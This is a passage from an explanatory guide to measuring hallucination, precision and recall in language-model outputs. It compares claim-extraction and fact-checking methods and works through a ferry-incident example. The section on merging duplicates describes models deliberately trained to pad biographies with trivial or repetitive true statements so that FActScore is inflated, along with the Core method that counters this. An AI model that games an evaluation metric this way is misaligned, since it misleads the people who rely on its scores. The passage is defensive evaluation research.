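Gunjal and Durrett tested this on 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and rested on evidence about the right person. Accuracy was 68.7% for bare facts, 73.4% with SAFE's rewriting step, 74.7% for molecular facts and 76.2% with a simple prompt to add context. The simple prompt also roughly doubled the average length of a fact, from 7.6 words to 15.6. When they reviewed 25 claims, they judged 52% of the molecular versions minimal, compared with 24% of SAFE's and 16% of the simple prompt's.

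Adding too much context can make a supported fact fail. If the extractor turned output A's passenger statement into "The Alder, whose engine had a service a week before, had 112 passengers on board", the passenger count would fail too, because the report doesn't mention the service. Precision would drop from 6/8 to 5/8. In a separate experiment with 812 claims, Gunjal and Durrett found unnecessary additions of this kind in 1.7% of SAFE's rewrites and 9.6% of the simple prompt's.

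The added context may also be wrong. Metropolitansky and Larson object that the molecular method relies on information stored in the language model about people with the same name, when it should rely on the text. Their extractor, Claimify, puts inferred context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", so a reviewer can see what it added. Through manual inspection, *TriQua* (2026) also found added information that wasn't in the text.

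Claimify discards a sentence if the context doesn't make its meaning clear. For example, "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" may or may not mean that each company did both. This avoids guessing, but it also discards any clear statements in the same sentence, and a model that writes vaguely has fewer of its statements checked.

Metropolitansky and Larson propose checking each fact twice, first as extracted and then with all the available context added. They treat missing context as a problem mainly if the verdict changes. With evidence from Google, 80.6% of Claimify's facts passed this test, against 78.2% to 78.4% for three other extractors, so the choice of extractor made little difference here.

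How much context a fact needs depends on the source it is checked against. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports that when the checker already had the relevant document, GPT-4's accuracy stayed at 75.3% after context was added, probably because the document made most references clear. Facts need more context when they are checked against a large collection of retrieved pages in which several people or events share a name.

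### Keeping negation, hedges and dates

Shortening a sentence can change its meaning. If an output says the engine "may have" had a service and the extractor drops "may", the model is judged on a stronger claim than it made. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) instructs its extractor to preserve negation, quantities, time markers and words that express possibility or obligation. *VetScore* (2026), which evaluates answers to veterinary questions, reports a manual check of 120 text segments that found problems in 11. The most common problem, found in five segments, was that the extractor had slightly altered the meaning.

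An extractor can also correct an error without anyone noticing. If it were given the incident report and changed output A's arrival time from 11:15 to 10:15, precision would rise to 7/8. In the retromorphic method, the extractor is therefore given only the output. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) goes further and has the extractor copy claims word for word. This conflicts with replacing pronouns, but an extractor can do both by copying the statement and putting any added context in brackets, as Claimify does.

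### Leaving out opinions and uncheckable statements

FActScore was designed for biographies, where almost every sentence states a fact. Other texts also contain jokes, advice and comparisons. For example, Song and colleagues report that SAFE listed "Betacyanin is like a superhero cape" as a claim. No evidence will support this comparison, so listing it lowers precision unfairly.

Their extractor, VeriScore, lists only verifiable claims, each describing a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. It extracted an average of 2.31 claims per sentence from continuations of non-fiction books but only 0.03 from short stories. Three annotators compared its lists with SAFE's on a range of texts and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgments. They favored lists with the most verifiable and the least unverifiable content, so the result mainly confirms that VeriScore filters as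 intended.

Filtering can also remove facts that should stay. Metropolitansky and Larson ran four extractors on 396 long answers from Microsoft Copilot. The fourth, DnD, splits sentences and adds context in one step. They then had GPT-4o break each sentence of the answers into pieces of information, label each piece as verifiable or not, and check whether the extracted claims covered it.

| Extractor | Claims | Claims that follow from the text | Verifiable information covered | Unverifiable information left out or only implied |
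|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |

VeriScore kept out nearly all the unverifiable material but missed almost half of what a checker could have verified. DnD had the opposite problem. Claimify, which uses a separate step to remove only the unverifiable part of a sentence, did well at both tasks. Its developers also designed the test, though they reviewed 80 sentences by hand and agreed with 97% of the coverage labels.

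These extractors are used to check claims against the web, which can't establish whether an opinion is true or false. Checking faithfulness only requires comparing the opinion with what the source expressed. If a review calls a film dull and a summary says the reviewer loved it, the summary contradicts its source. An evaluator measuring faithfulness should therefore keep opinions and advice that the output attributes to the source, and drop only material such as greetings, questions and figures of speech.

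### Merging duplicates

Repeating a supported fact raises precision, as the two engine statements do for output A. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, showed how much this can inflate a score. A biography of the footballer Adil Rami by GPT-3.5 scored 81.5% on FActScore. When they instead asked for something obviously true about him, repeated in different words, the text scored 100%. It said that he is a professional football player, is part of a football squad and is a player in a football league.

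For a larger test, they trained two models, Mistral-7B and the much weaker GPT-2, to write biographies full of either trivial or repetitive statements. They scored the results with FActScore, alone and with their selection method, Core:

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, normal | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, trivial | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
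| GPT-2, trivial | 82.2% | 0.68% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.35% |

GPT-2's trivial biographies scored 28 points higher than Mistral's normal ones. Repetition was less effective for GPT-2, probably because a model has to state something true about a person before repeating it can raise the score.

Core works on the extracted list before any checking against the evidence:

1. It compares every pair of facts. If one implies the other, at most one of them can stay.
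2. It gives each fact a weight for how informative it is. The evaluator first lists statements that are true of almost any subject, such as "X is a person" or "X breathes". A model then estimates the probability of the fact given each of these statements.
3. It selects the set of facts with the highest total weight. A minimum share of the set must also follow from the sentences that the facts came from, which limits the extractor's own errors.

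If c is the fact and h is one of the near-universal statements, the weight is:

- Weight of c = the smallest value of −log P(c | h) over all h

A fact that is almost certain to be true of anyone has a probability near one and a weight near zero. Core subtracts a small amount from every weight, which makes the weights of such facts negative and excludes them.

An earlier version of the paper by Jiang and colleagues uses an example text that repeatedly says Rami plays football and wrongly calls him a center-forward. The text yields nine facts, eight of them supported, so precision is 89%. Core keeps four facts, three of them supported, and precision falls to 75%. The pair rule would drop "The ferry lost engine power" from output A because it follows from "The engine failed at 08:40". Precision would then be 5/7.

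The weights also affect whether Core splits a compound statement. Core keeps the statement whole if it is less probable than the product of its two parts' probabilities. Otherwise a model could hedge by asserting every possibility. For example, "The coin lands heads and tails" would score 50% if split, since one half must be right, but Core keeps it whole and gives it zero.

In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues changed some of the supported facts in normal biographies to false ones, then added trivial or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, the altered biographies got a higher FActScore than the originals, but they never did with Core.

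Core also lowers the scores of texts that weren't written to inflate them. Under a version of the score that uses web evidence, Mistral's normal answers to medical questions fell from 83.4% to 71.3%. Merging also counts a repeated error only once, so output A would score no lower if it gave the wrong arrival time three times. The method depends on a model correctly judging whether one fact implies another, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't stop every way of inflating a score.

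Source lists also need merging, because several retrieved documents may report the same fact and recall would count it each time. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) extracts facts passage by passage, groups similar ones and keeps one from each group. This can drop a distinct fact that is worded like another. "The ferry returned at 10:15" and "The ferry returned at 11:15" are nearly identical, but neither implies the other, so a rule like Core's would keep both.

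### Using whole sentences instead

An evaluator could avoid most of these choices by checking whole sentences. Sentences are easy to count, keep their qualifiers, and are cheaper to check. They also need no extraction step, which can add or lose facts. In *MiniCheck*, splitting claims into two to four facts raised GPT-4's accuracy only from 75.3% to 75.6%, while the cost of the test rose from $107 to $212. The effect on seven smaller checkers ranged from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 1.2. *FaithLens* (2025) reports some improvement from splitting, but at two to four times the cost.

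Splitting a claim into parts can make checking worse. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting raised F1 by 0.06 on a set of claims where each part had its own evidence. When the parts shared the evidence for the whole claim, the gain almost disappeared, and on another set F1 fell by 0.07. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), breaking numerical claims into sub-questions also lowered performance, mainly because some of the questions were irrelevant.

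These experiments mostly test whether a checker can reach the right verdict on a whole claim. A hallucination rate also requires a count of how much is wrong, and this should be a count of facts because sentences are too coarse. *Averaging Bias* (2026) reports an average of 4.7 facts per sentence in one collection of summaries and 5.0 in another. Suppose output A's eight facts were spread evenly over four sentences. If both errors were in one sentence, three of the four sentences would pass, for a precision of 75%. If they were in different sentences, precision would be 50%, although the facts would be the same. Whole sentences are still a sensible unit for deciding which outputs need review.

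### Checking a sample of the lists

Before relying on an extractor, an evaluator should read a sample of its lists next to the texts they came from and look for three kinds of error. Each can distort output A's precision of 75%:

- **Missed facts.** If the list omits the engine service, precision rises to 6/7, or 86%.
- **Invented facts.** If the extractor adds that the ferry carried cars, which neither text mentions, precision falls to 6/9, or 67%, and the model gets the blame.
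- **Facts without their context.** If "The ferry got back at 11:15" becomes "The ferry got back", the report supports it, and precision rises to 7/8, or 88%.

The reader finds facts invented during extraction by comparing each fact with the output it came from, not with the source. A fact that is in the output belongs on the list even if the source doesn't support it. Wanner and colleagues recommend removing any fact that isn't supported by the sentence it was extracted from. This raised the average FActScore for all seven of their methods, but the scores still ranged from 27.6% to 38.0%, so filtering doesn't make different extractors interchangeable.

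Missed facts take more work to find, because the reader has to search the text for what isn't on the list. They can also be far more common than invented ones. *Peerify* (2026) compares extractors on peer reviews of scientific papers. Fenice listed 739 claims and covered 53.8% of a reference list, while Gemma listed 2,464 and covered 76.2%. Their precision against the reference list was almost the same, at about 87%, so checking only for invented claims would not have revealed the difference in coverage.

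A sample check can be small. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors read 410 claims from 15 responses and found one claim that misstated the response, 13 that made no sense without their context, and three missing claims. A language model can check more texts, but its judgments are only a rough substitute for a person's. In *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), a model's ratings had a correlation of 0.6 with human ratings of claim quality and 0.68 with human counts of missing claims.

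The effect of faulty facts on the score matters more than their number. *VetScore* corrected the faulty lists in its sample by hand and reran the checker. The scores for those segments changed by an average of 0.07, or 0.006 when averaged across all 120 segments.

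## How to choose the source facts that recall counts

Recall is the share of listed source facts that the output conveys, so it depends on which facts the evaluator lists. Precision doesn't require this choice, because it counts every fact in the output. The table shows the recall of the two ferry outputs under five different choices.

For the third row, suppose a port official has also written a summary of the incident, with five facts: the engine failed at 08:40, a tug towed the ferry back, the ferry was back by 10:15, passengers can claim refunds, and repairs will take a week. The last two aren't in the incident report. "Weighted facts" below explains the weights in the last row.

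| What recall counts | Output A | Output B | Suitable when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every source fact | 5/10 (50%) | 2/10 (20%) | The output should leave nothing out |
| Key facts 5, 6, 8 and 9 | 3/4 (75%) | 2/4 (50%) | The output should select what matters |
| Facts in the official's summary | 2/5 (40%) | 2/5 (40%) | A person wrote a good text from the same source |
| A fixed number of facts, here eight | 6/8 (75%) | 2/8 (25%) | Nobody can list what a good output would contain |
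| Every source fact, weighted | 7/11 (64%) | 4/11 (36%) | Some facts matter much more than others |

Output A's lead over output B ranges from zero to 50 percentage points, although neither text changes.

### Every source fact

Counting every source fact makes sense for tasks such as rewriting a notice in plainer language or turning a short database record into sentences. It also worked for Santillana's explanations of race decisions, because fixed rules determined what each explanation had to cover.

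*Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2025) separates tasks that require every source claim from tasks that call for selection. In both, the model gets a list of claims and writes a text based on them. In the "full" setting, the text has to include every claim and add nothing, and the score is F1. In the "partial" setting, the model can choose the relevant claims, and the score is precision alone.

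One of the partial tasks is to summarize a BBC article, which contains 30.6 claims on average, in about 20 to 25 words. A summary that short might have room for four claims, a recall of 13%, and better writing could not raise it much. For a task like this, recall over every source fact mostly measures the summary's length. Dropping recall avoids this problem but leaves omissions unmeasured.

Requiring every fact is also a very strict test of a whole output. He and colleagues report that leading models hallucinated in over 70% of outputs in the full setting, because no model achieved a perfect F1 on more than 30% of them. But leaving out a claim also makes F1 imperfect, so some of those outputs may contain no unsupported facts. The biography-writing task supplied an average of 50.5 claims. A model with a 99% chance of including each of 50 claims would include all of them only about 60% of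 the time, if omissions were independent.

### Key facts

A summary has to leave some facts out, so its recall should count only the facts worth including. Suppose the key facts in the ferry report are the engine failure, the tow, the treatment of two passengers and the minor nature of their injuries. Output A conveys the first three, so its recall rises from 50% to 75%. Recall no longer counts the departure time, the date and the number of crew, which Output A omits, or the number of passengers and the cancelled sailings, which it includes.

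Song, Su and colleagues (2024), in *FineSurE*, used key facts to evaluate summaries. A language model first looks for errors in each sentence of the summary. It then goes through the key facts and notes which sentences, if any, convey each one. This gives three scores:

- Faithfulness = summary sentences without a factual error / all summary sentences
- Completeness = key facts that the summary conveys / all key facts
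- Conciseness = summary sentences that convey at least one key fact / all summary sentences

Completeness is recall with the key facts as the denominator. FineSurE's main example has a three-sentence summary and four key facts. One sentence has no errors, so faithfulness is 33%. The summary conveys three of the key facts, so completeness is 75%. Two of the sentences convey at least one key fact, so conciseness is 66%, rounded down.

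Precision is the share of the output that the source supports, while conciseness is the share that conveys a listed key fact. In the FineSurE example, two sentences convey a key fact but only one sentence is free of errors, so at least one sentence with an error counts towards conciseness.

A statement can also be accurate without being important. Output A's precision is 75%, but only four of its eight facts convey a key fact: two about the engine, one about the tow and one about the treatment. Its conciseness, counted by fact, is therefore 50%. If the evaluator decided that the number of passengers and the cancelled sailings were also key facts, conciseness would rise to 75% and precision would stay the same. Counting by sentence, as FineSurE does, is more lenient, because a long sentence with one key fact and five trivial ones counts as fully concise.

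The difference can be large in practice. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, tested 28 models on 1,800 conversations, from customer service chats to long meetings. They used completeness and conciseness as FineSurE defines them, but measured faithfulness by fact, which makes it the same as precision. The results for meetings include:

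| Model | Completeness | Conciseness | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.7% | 63.6% | 98.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.6% | 63.2% | 97.7% |

Almost everything in GPT-5's summaries was accurate, but more than a third of the sentences conveyed no key fact. GPT-5 and Gemini had nearly the same precision and conciseness, but Gemini left out about twice as many key facts, a difference that only the completeness score shows. Newer models have since replaced both.

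Improving a summary's completeness tends to reduce its conciseness, and vice versa. Liu, Ding and Henao (2026), in *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking*, attribute this to the limited number of words in a summary. Adding detail to cover more key facts risks including unimportant material, and cutting unimportant material risks losing a key fact. They trained models to favor one or the other on request. Adding the two scores together wasn't enough, because a summary with 90% completeness and 10% conciseness has the same total as one with the scores reversed, so they adjusted the total by the difference between the scores, in the direction the user asked for.

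Reporting completeness alone rewards long summaries. A summary that copied the whole ferry report would convey all four key facts, but its conciseness, counted by fact, would be only 40% because six of the ten copied facts aren't key.

#### Who chooses the key facts

Song and colleagues think people are best suited to choose the key facts, because which facts matter most depends on the field. For a medical consultation, the list should include all the symptoms and the doctor's recommended treatment. For a sales call, it should include the customer's problem and what the company will do about it.

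When nobody has written a list of key facts, FineSurE uses a language model to split a human-written summary into at most 16 of them. In a test on 2,500 news summaries by 25 systems, completeness scores had a correlation of 0.69 with human-derived scores when people wrote the key facts, and 0.57 when GPT-4 did. G-Eval, which has GPT-4 rate the summary, had a correlation of 0.31. The human-derived scores used the same human key facts, which gives those facts an advantage in this comparison. GPT-4's key facts still put the 25 systems in nearly the same order as the human-derived scores, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.95 for the human key facts.

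Zhou and colleagues took key facts from the conversation itself, in three steps:

1. Gemini 3 Pro listed candidate key facts.
2. It reviewed its own list and rejected 4,759 of them as not essential.
3. Four of the researchers, working in two groups, looked at the rejected facts and restored 1,659 that both groups considered key.

The final list has 27,631 key facts, or about 15 per conversation. The researchers reviewed only the facts that Gemini had rejected, so 94% of the list rests on Gemini's judgment alone. They could restore a rejected fact, but the procedure didn't include removing facts that Gemini had kept or adding ones it had never listed. Their agreement on the rejected facts was moderate to substantial, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

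The number of key facts grows much more slowly than the length of the source. The screenplays in this collection are about 60 times as long as the everyday chats but have only about twice as many key facts, 17.6 compared with 8.6. Key-fact recall for a long source therefore depends heavily on which small part of the source the list of key facts covers.

Whoever makes the list should finish it before looking at any outputs and use the same list for every system. In *When to Remember, When to Abstain* (2026), a study of what AI agents keep in memory, a language model instead writes a new list each time it judges coverage, so the denominator can change between judgments. If a judge listed all ten ferry facts when scoring output A but only the four key facts when scoring output B, both outputs would have a recall of 50%.

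### Facts in a reference text

A reference text is a human-written text for the same task. Its facts are a convenient list for recall because the writer has already decided what to include. This works well if the writer had the same source as the model and another competent writer would have made similar choices, but often neither is true.

#### Writers choose different facts

*Not Worth Mentioning?* (Zeldes, Conhaim and Levine, 2026) measured how much summaries of the same document differ. It used 32 English documents of 16 kinds, including news, court proceedings and fiction, with five summaries per document. It divided the documents into 3,779 short units, mostly single clauses, and marked which units each summary mentioned.

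A typical summary mentioned about 10% of a document's units, but about 28% appeared in at least one of the five summaries. Of those, the largest group appeared in only one summary. A model could therefore have high recall against one person's summary and low recall against another's, even if both summaries were good.

Using several reference texts makes the list more stable. Zeldes and colleagues score each unit by the number of summaries that mention it, and those counts can also serve as weights for recall. Suppose five people summarized the ferry report. All five mentioned the engine failure, four the tow, three the treatment, two the return time and one the minor injuries. Output A conveys the first three, which are worth 12 of the 15 points, so its weighted recall is 80%. Without weights, it would be 3/5, or 60%.

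Another approach is to combine all the facts in several good answers. In *VeriFact*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for 1,096 questions that people had asked online or put to chatbots. For each of the 447 questions from Reddit, they extracted facts from at least two popular human answers. For the other 649, they had four language models write answers and kept the facts that a web search supported. They excluded questions such as what the top ten restaurants in Tokyo are, because no list of facts could cover all the reasonable answers.

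These lists average 64 facts for the Reddit questions and 71 for the others. A short answer can't include that many, even if it gives the reader everything they need. A list built from models' answers also can't include a fact that all four models missed. Llama 3.1 405B helped write the reference answers and was also one of the twelve models tested, which probably raised its recall.

#### When the writer knew more than the model

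Hospital discharge summaries show how far a reference text can go beyond the source. A physician writes one when a patient leaves, to explain what happened during the stay and what should happen next. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (Dua, Wolff and colleagues, 2026) compares physicians' summaries with ones that language models wrote from the patients' clinical notes. Its method, FairSumEval, checks whether the notes support each fact in either summary and whether the other summary conveys it.

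The study used 200 admissions from MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records. Llama-3.3-70B, a general model, and Med42-v2-70B, a medical one, each summarized every admission from the same notes. A third model, GPT-OSS 120B, was both the extractor and the checker.

The physicians' summaries contained 33,522 facts, and the notes supported only 6,301 of them, or 18.8%. The other 27,221 may still be correct, because they may record decisions made at discharge, conversations with the patient, plans for further treatment or the physician's own conclusions. The notes also didn't include laboratory results or medication orders in table form.

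The following percentages come from the study's counts for all 200 admissions:

| | General model | Medical model |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of all reference facts | 2,607/33,522 (7.8%) | 3,350/33,522 (10.0%) |
| Recall of reference facts that the notes support | 2,091/6,301 (33.2%) | 2,700/6,301 (42.9%) |
| Recall of reference facts that the notes don't support | 516/27,221 (1.9%) | 650/27,221 (2.4%) |
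| Precision, with the notes as the standard | 6,814/10,417 (65.4%) | 7,560/11,900 (63.5%) |

The general model's recall of 7.8% understates its performance, because most of the reference facts weren't in its notes. A model that conveyed every supported fact and nothing else would reach only 18.8%. Of the 30,915 reference facts that the general model didn't convey, 4,210 were in its notes, and only those can fairly be counted as omissions. Its recall of supported facts, which counts only facts in the notes, was 33.2%. That is still low, although some of the omitted facts may have been unimportant, since the study gives every fact equal weight.

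Recall against the whole reference text also conflicts with precision. A model that guessed a follow-up appointment and happened to match the physician would gain recall, even though the notes didn't support the appointment. Word-overlap measures such as ROUGE have a similar problem. For the general model, ROUGE-L had a correlation of 0.49 with agreement on unsupported facts but only 0.10 with agreement on supported ones. Choosing a model by its ROUGE score could therefore favor one that reproduces what physicians usually write over one that reports what the notes contain.

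The physicians' summaries, which the general model hadn't seen, included 946 (26%) of its 3,603 unsupported facts. Some of these matches may be reasonable inferences that the checker rejected because its instructions required the notes to state or clearly paraphrase every detail.

Dua and colleagues report agreement between the two summaries as an overlap score instead of recall. If r is the number of supported facts in the reference text, g is the number in the output and m is the average of the matches counted in each direction, the score is:

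- Overlap = m / (r + g − m)

Like F1, this score combines omissions and additions in one number. The medical model conveyed more of the supported reference facts than the general model (42.9% against 33.2%), but its average overlap was lower (0.236 against 0.255), probably because it also added more supported facts that the physicians had left out (4,829 against 3,574). Whether those additions are useful detail or clutter depends on the reader, and reporting recall separately avoids having to decide.

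The study's design doesn't seem to explain the 18.8% figure. The models could take in only about 5,650 tokens (words or parts of words) of notes, so in 86 of the 200 admissions they missed the latest notes, which are the most likely to mention plans for discharge. Support was even lower, at 14.3%, in the 114 admissions where all the notes fitted. When the team repeated the study with two other models and extracted the facts again, support was 18.3%. Five clinicians checked a small sample and agreed with 19 of 20 verdicts on whether the notes supported a fact.

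An evaluator who takes the list from a reference text should therefore first check each fact against the source and count only the supported ones in the recall denominator. The evaluator can report the rest separately, as a measure of what the source lacks. In the ferry example, this removes the refunds and the repairs from the official's list, and recall rises from 2/5 to 2/3 for both outputs.

The same check is worth making for key facts taken from a human-written summary, as FineSurE's automatic ones are, because a key fact that the source doesn't contain would lower the recall of every faithful output.

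### A fixed number of facts

Sometimes there is no source or reference text, such as when someone asks a chatbot to explain the causes of the First World War. Nobody can list every fact that a good answer might include, so *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a target number of facts instead of a list.

The measure comes from SAFE, the 2024 method whose extractor appeared in the previous section. If S is the number of supported facts in the output and K is the target, then:

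- Recall at K = min(S / K, 1)

Here, K is the number of supported facts that a user would want in a good answer, not the number of source facts conveyed, as in the earlier formula for recall. An output with at least K supported facts has a recall of 100%, and further facts don't raise it.

Output A's recall is 6/8, or 75%, with a target of eight. It would be 100% with a target of five and 30% with a target of 20. Recall therefore depends on a target that the evaluator has to choose without looking at what the output should say.

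Recall at K can't identify a missing fact because it doesn't compare the output with a list of source facts. Output A would still score 75% if it replaced the engine failure, the tow and the injuries with the date, the number of crew and the departure time, as long as it still had six supported facts. Output A also gets credit for both of its statements about the engine.

Nor does the measure add much to precision. S is precision multiplied by N, the total number of facts in the output, so the formula can also be written as:

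- Recall at K = min(precision × N / K, 1)

For a fixed K, an output's precision and number of facts determine its recall at K. Recall at K is effectively a measure of length that gives no credit for unsupported facts, but it prevents a model from getting a high F1 by stating one safe fact.

In VeriScore, Song and colleagues set K for each type of question to the median number of facts in the tested models' answers. K ranged from 11 for general chatbot requests to 32 for a set of questions that ask for long factual answers. This avoids an arbitrary target but makes each model's score depend on the other models' answers. Adding several long-winded models to the test would raise K and lower a concise model's recall, even though its answers stayed the same.

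Song and colleagues acknowledge that the measure favors longer outputs. They found that a newer version of GPT-3.5 averaged 8.6 sentences per answer and scored 43.5, while an earlier version averaged 16.0 sentences and scored 56.0. They attribute the newer version's low score to its shorter answers, which lowered its recall.

Liu and colleagues object that using one K for a whole set of questions ignores differences between them and may misrepresent how much an answer covers. With a K of 20, a complete answer to a question that needs only five facts has a recall of 25%, while an answer that gives 20 of the 60 facts a question needs has a recall of 100%.

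A fixed number of facts is therefore a last resort for open-ended questions, and it works best when all the models have the same instructions about length. It is a poor choice for measuring faithfulness, because the source provides a list of facts to count.

### Weighted facts

With a list of key facts, each source fact counts either fully or not at all, so Output A loses as much recall for omitting that the injuries were minor as it would for omitting the engine failure. An evaluator can instead keep every source fact and give each one a weight.

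Jafari and colleagues do this for questions without a supplied source. Their method has four steps:

1. A search tool retrieves documents for the question, from Wikipedia or the web.
2. A language model extracts facts from them and merges near-duplicates.
3. A model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance (r), meaning how directly it helps to answer the question, and for salience (s), meaning how central it is to the topic.
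4. The method converts the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and combines them into a weight.

The formula for the weight is:

- Importance = α × (r − 1)/4 + β × (s − 1)/4

The evaluator sets α and β according to how much relevance and salience should matter. Weighted recall is then:

- Weighted recall = total importance of the facts conveyed / total importance of all the facts

Suppose a model rates the four key facts in the ferry report 5 for both relevance and salience, and the other six facts 2 for both. With α and β both set to 1, each key fact has a weight of 2 and each other fact has a weight of 0.5, for a total of 11. Output A conveys three key facts and two others, with a total weight of 7, so its weighted recall is 64%. This is between its recall on all facts (50%) and its recall on key facts alone (75%). Output B conveys two key facts, with a total weight of 4, so its weighted recall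 is 36%.

A fact with the lowest rating on both scales has zero weight, so it doesn't affect recall. An evaluator can also rank the facts by importance and count only the top few, which turns the weights into a list of key facts.

Jafari and colleagues tested six models on 183 requests for biographies and 200 questions from each of two other collections, LongFact and LongForm. These are the results with every fact weighted equally:

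| Model | Biographies: precision | Biographies: recall | LongFact: precision | LongFact: recall | LongForm: precision | LongForm: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 5.0% | 35.9% | 30.3% | 22.7% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.0% | 9.9% | 34.4% | 31.8% | 27.7% | 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.3% | 3.0% | 36.5% | 34.7% | 20.1% | 4.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 9.9% | 4.8% | 35.5% | 37.9% | 20.7% | 6.2% |
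| GPT-4o mini | 13.3% | 9.1% | 38.6% | 42.6% | 33.4% | 7.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 14.1% | 10.9% | 28.6% | 44.4% | 24.5% | 8.3% |

Jafari and colleagues conclude that current models do substantially better on precision than on recall. That holds for every model on biographies and LongForm, but not on LongFact, where Mistral, GPT-4o mini and Gemini had higher recall than precision. The six models are also small or old by current standards.

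The very low precision for biographies probably reflects the limits of the retrieved evidence as much as the models' accuracy. In the FActScore study, Wikipedia supported 58.3% of the facts in ChatGPT's biographies, so GPT-4o mini, a later model, was probably right more than 13.3% of the time. The retrieved documents yielded an average of 11.4 facts per biography, while the models made roughly 28 to 38 claims, so many true claims would have had nothing to support them. The method separates unsupported claims from contradicted ones, and the unsupported ones were the largest group for every model and collection.

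The recall figures also depend on how the extractor chose the facts. Its instructions were to list as many facts as possible, but also to include ones that offer new insights or "something unusual about the topic", and to avoid general statements. This favours details that a model is less likely to mention, which would lower recall even before any weighting.

Longer answers didn't always improve recall by much. On LongFact, Gemini made about 60 claims per answer and GPT-4o mini about 38. Gemini's recall was only 1.8 points higher, and its precision was 10 points lower.

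When Jafari and colleagues ranked the facts by importance, the models conveyed the few most important ones better than the full list. Salience better predicted which single fact a model would mention, while relevance mattered more for broader coverage. This suggests that low recall over every fact partly reflects the omission of minor details. An evaluator can test for this by reporting both weighted and unweighted recall.

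The relevance and salience ratings may overlap more than the formula implies. In the description of the method, salience is how central a fact is to the topic, but in the instructions to the model, it is how important the fact is for answering the question, compared with the other facts on the list. The second definition is close to relevance, so adding the two ratings may count much the same quality twice. Because the model rates salience by comparing facts, a fact's weight can also change when the list changes.

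Human ratings of importance have limits too. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) had 18 experts rate how important it was for a summary to answer various questions. It warns against treating their ratings as a gold standard, because what people call important may differ from what they include when they write a summary.

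## How to decide whether one text supports a fact from the other

Once the facts are listed, a checker compares each output fact with the source to measure precision and the hallucination rate, and each source fact with the output to measure recall.

We need separate checks for whether the source supports a fact in the output and whether the output conveys a fact in the source, because a specific statement implies a general one but not the reverse. Suppose the incident report says the Alder carried 112 passengers and an output says it carried more than 100. The report supports the output's statement, but the output doesn't convey that there were 112.

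### A rule for each verdict

*FaithLens* counts a claim c as faithful if an ordinary reader would agree with the sentence "According to the given doc, c is true". The same test can be extended to all three verdicts on an output fact:

- Supported: someone who had read only the source would say that, according to it, the fact is true.
- Contradicted: they would say that, according to the source, the fact is false.
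- Absent: they couldn't say either way.

For recall, we check each source fact against the output. The output supports a source fact if someone who has read only the output would say that the fact is true according to that text.

Many checkers merge contradicted and absent facts into one verdict. For example, *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tells a model to reject a claim if any important part of it is missing from the evidence, contradicted, numerically wrong, too broad or embellished. A single verdict is enough to calculate precision, but not to split the hallucination rate into contradicted and absent facts.

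### Hard cases

The table applies these rules to six statements that an output about the ferry might contain. The numbers refer to the list of ten source facts.

| Statement in the output | Verdict | Source fact conveyed |
|---|---|---|
| A tugboat brought the vessel back to harbor | Supported | 6 |
| The engine failed half an hour after the ferry left | Supported | None |
| About 110 passengers were on board | Supported | 3, if rounding is acceptable |
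| The ferry may have had engine trouble | Supported | None |
| Two passengers received treatment in a hospital | Absent | 8 |
| Two passengers had serious injuries | Contradicted | None |

Strict checkers often reject fair paraphrases. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) describes a commercial checker that combines the verdicts of three models. On a set of claims from Wikipedia, it accepted only 71% of the supported ones, while one of the three models alone accepted 88%. In a sample of the combined checker's errors, most were fair paraphrases it rejected or claims it did not confirm because a trivial detail was missing.

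**Facts that need two passages.** The report gives a departure at 08:10 and an engine failure at 08:40. Together, these support the statement that the engine failed half an hour after departure, even though the phrase "half an hour" doesn't appear in the report. The statement conveys neither source fact, because a reader who saw only the statement wouldn't know either time.

**Rounding.** "About 110" is a fair description of 112, but "exactly 110" contradicts it. The evaluator should decide in advance how much rounding to accept, and whether a rounded figure is good enough for recall. A program that only compares digits is a poor substitute for such a rule. GauntletScore includes one, which rejected 107 supported claims and 29 unsupported ones in a test on 29,320 claims. That is about 0.5% of each kind, so the program did roughly as much harm as good.

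An output can be more cautious than its source and still be supported, although it conveys less, but it can't be more confident. If the report says that dirty fuel may have caused the failure and the output says that it did, the output's claim counts as absent from the report, because the report neither establishes that cause nor rules it out.

When a report supports only part of a statement, splitting the statement is fairer to the output. Here, the output says that two passengers were treated in a hospital. The report implies that they were treated but doesn't mention a hospital, so the statement as a whole is unsupported, even though it conveys fact 8. Splitting it gives one supported fact and one absent fact.

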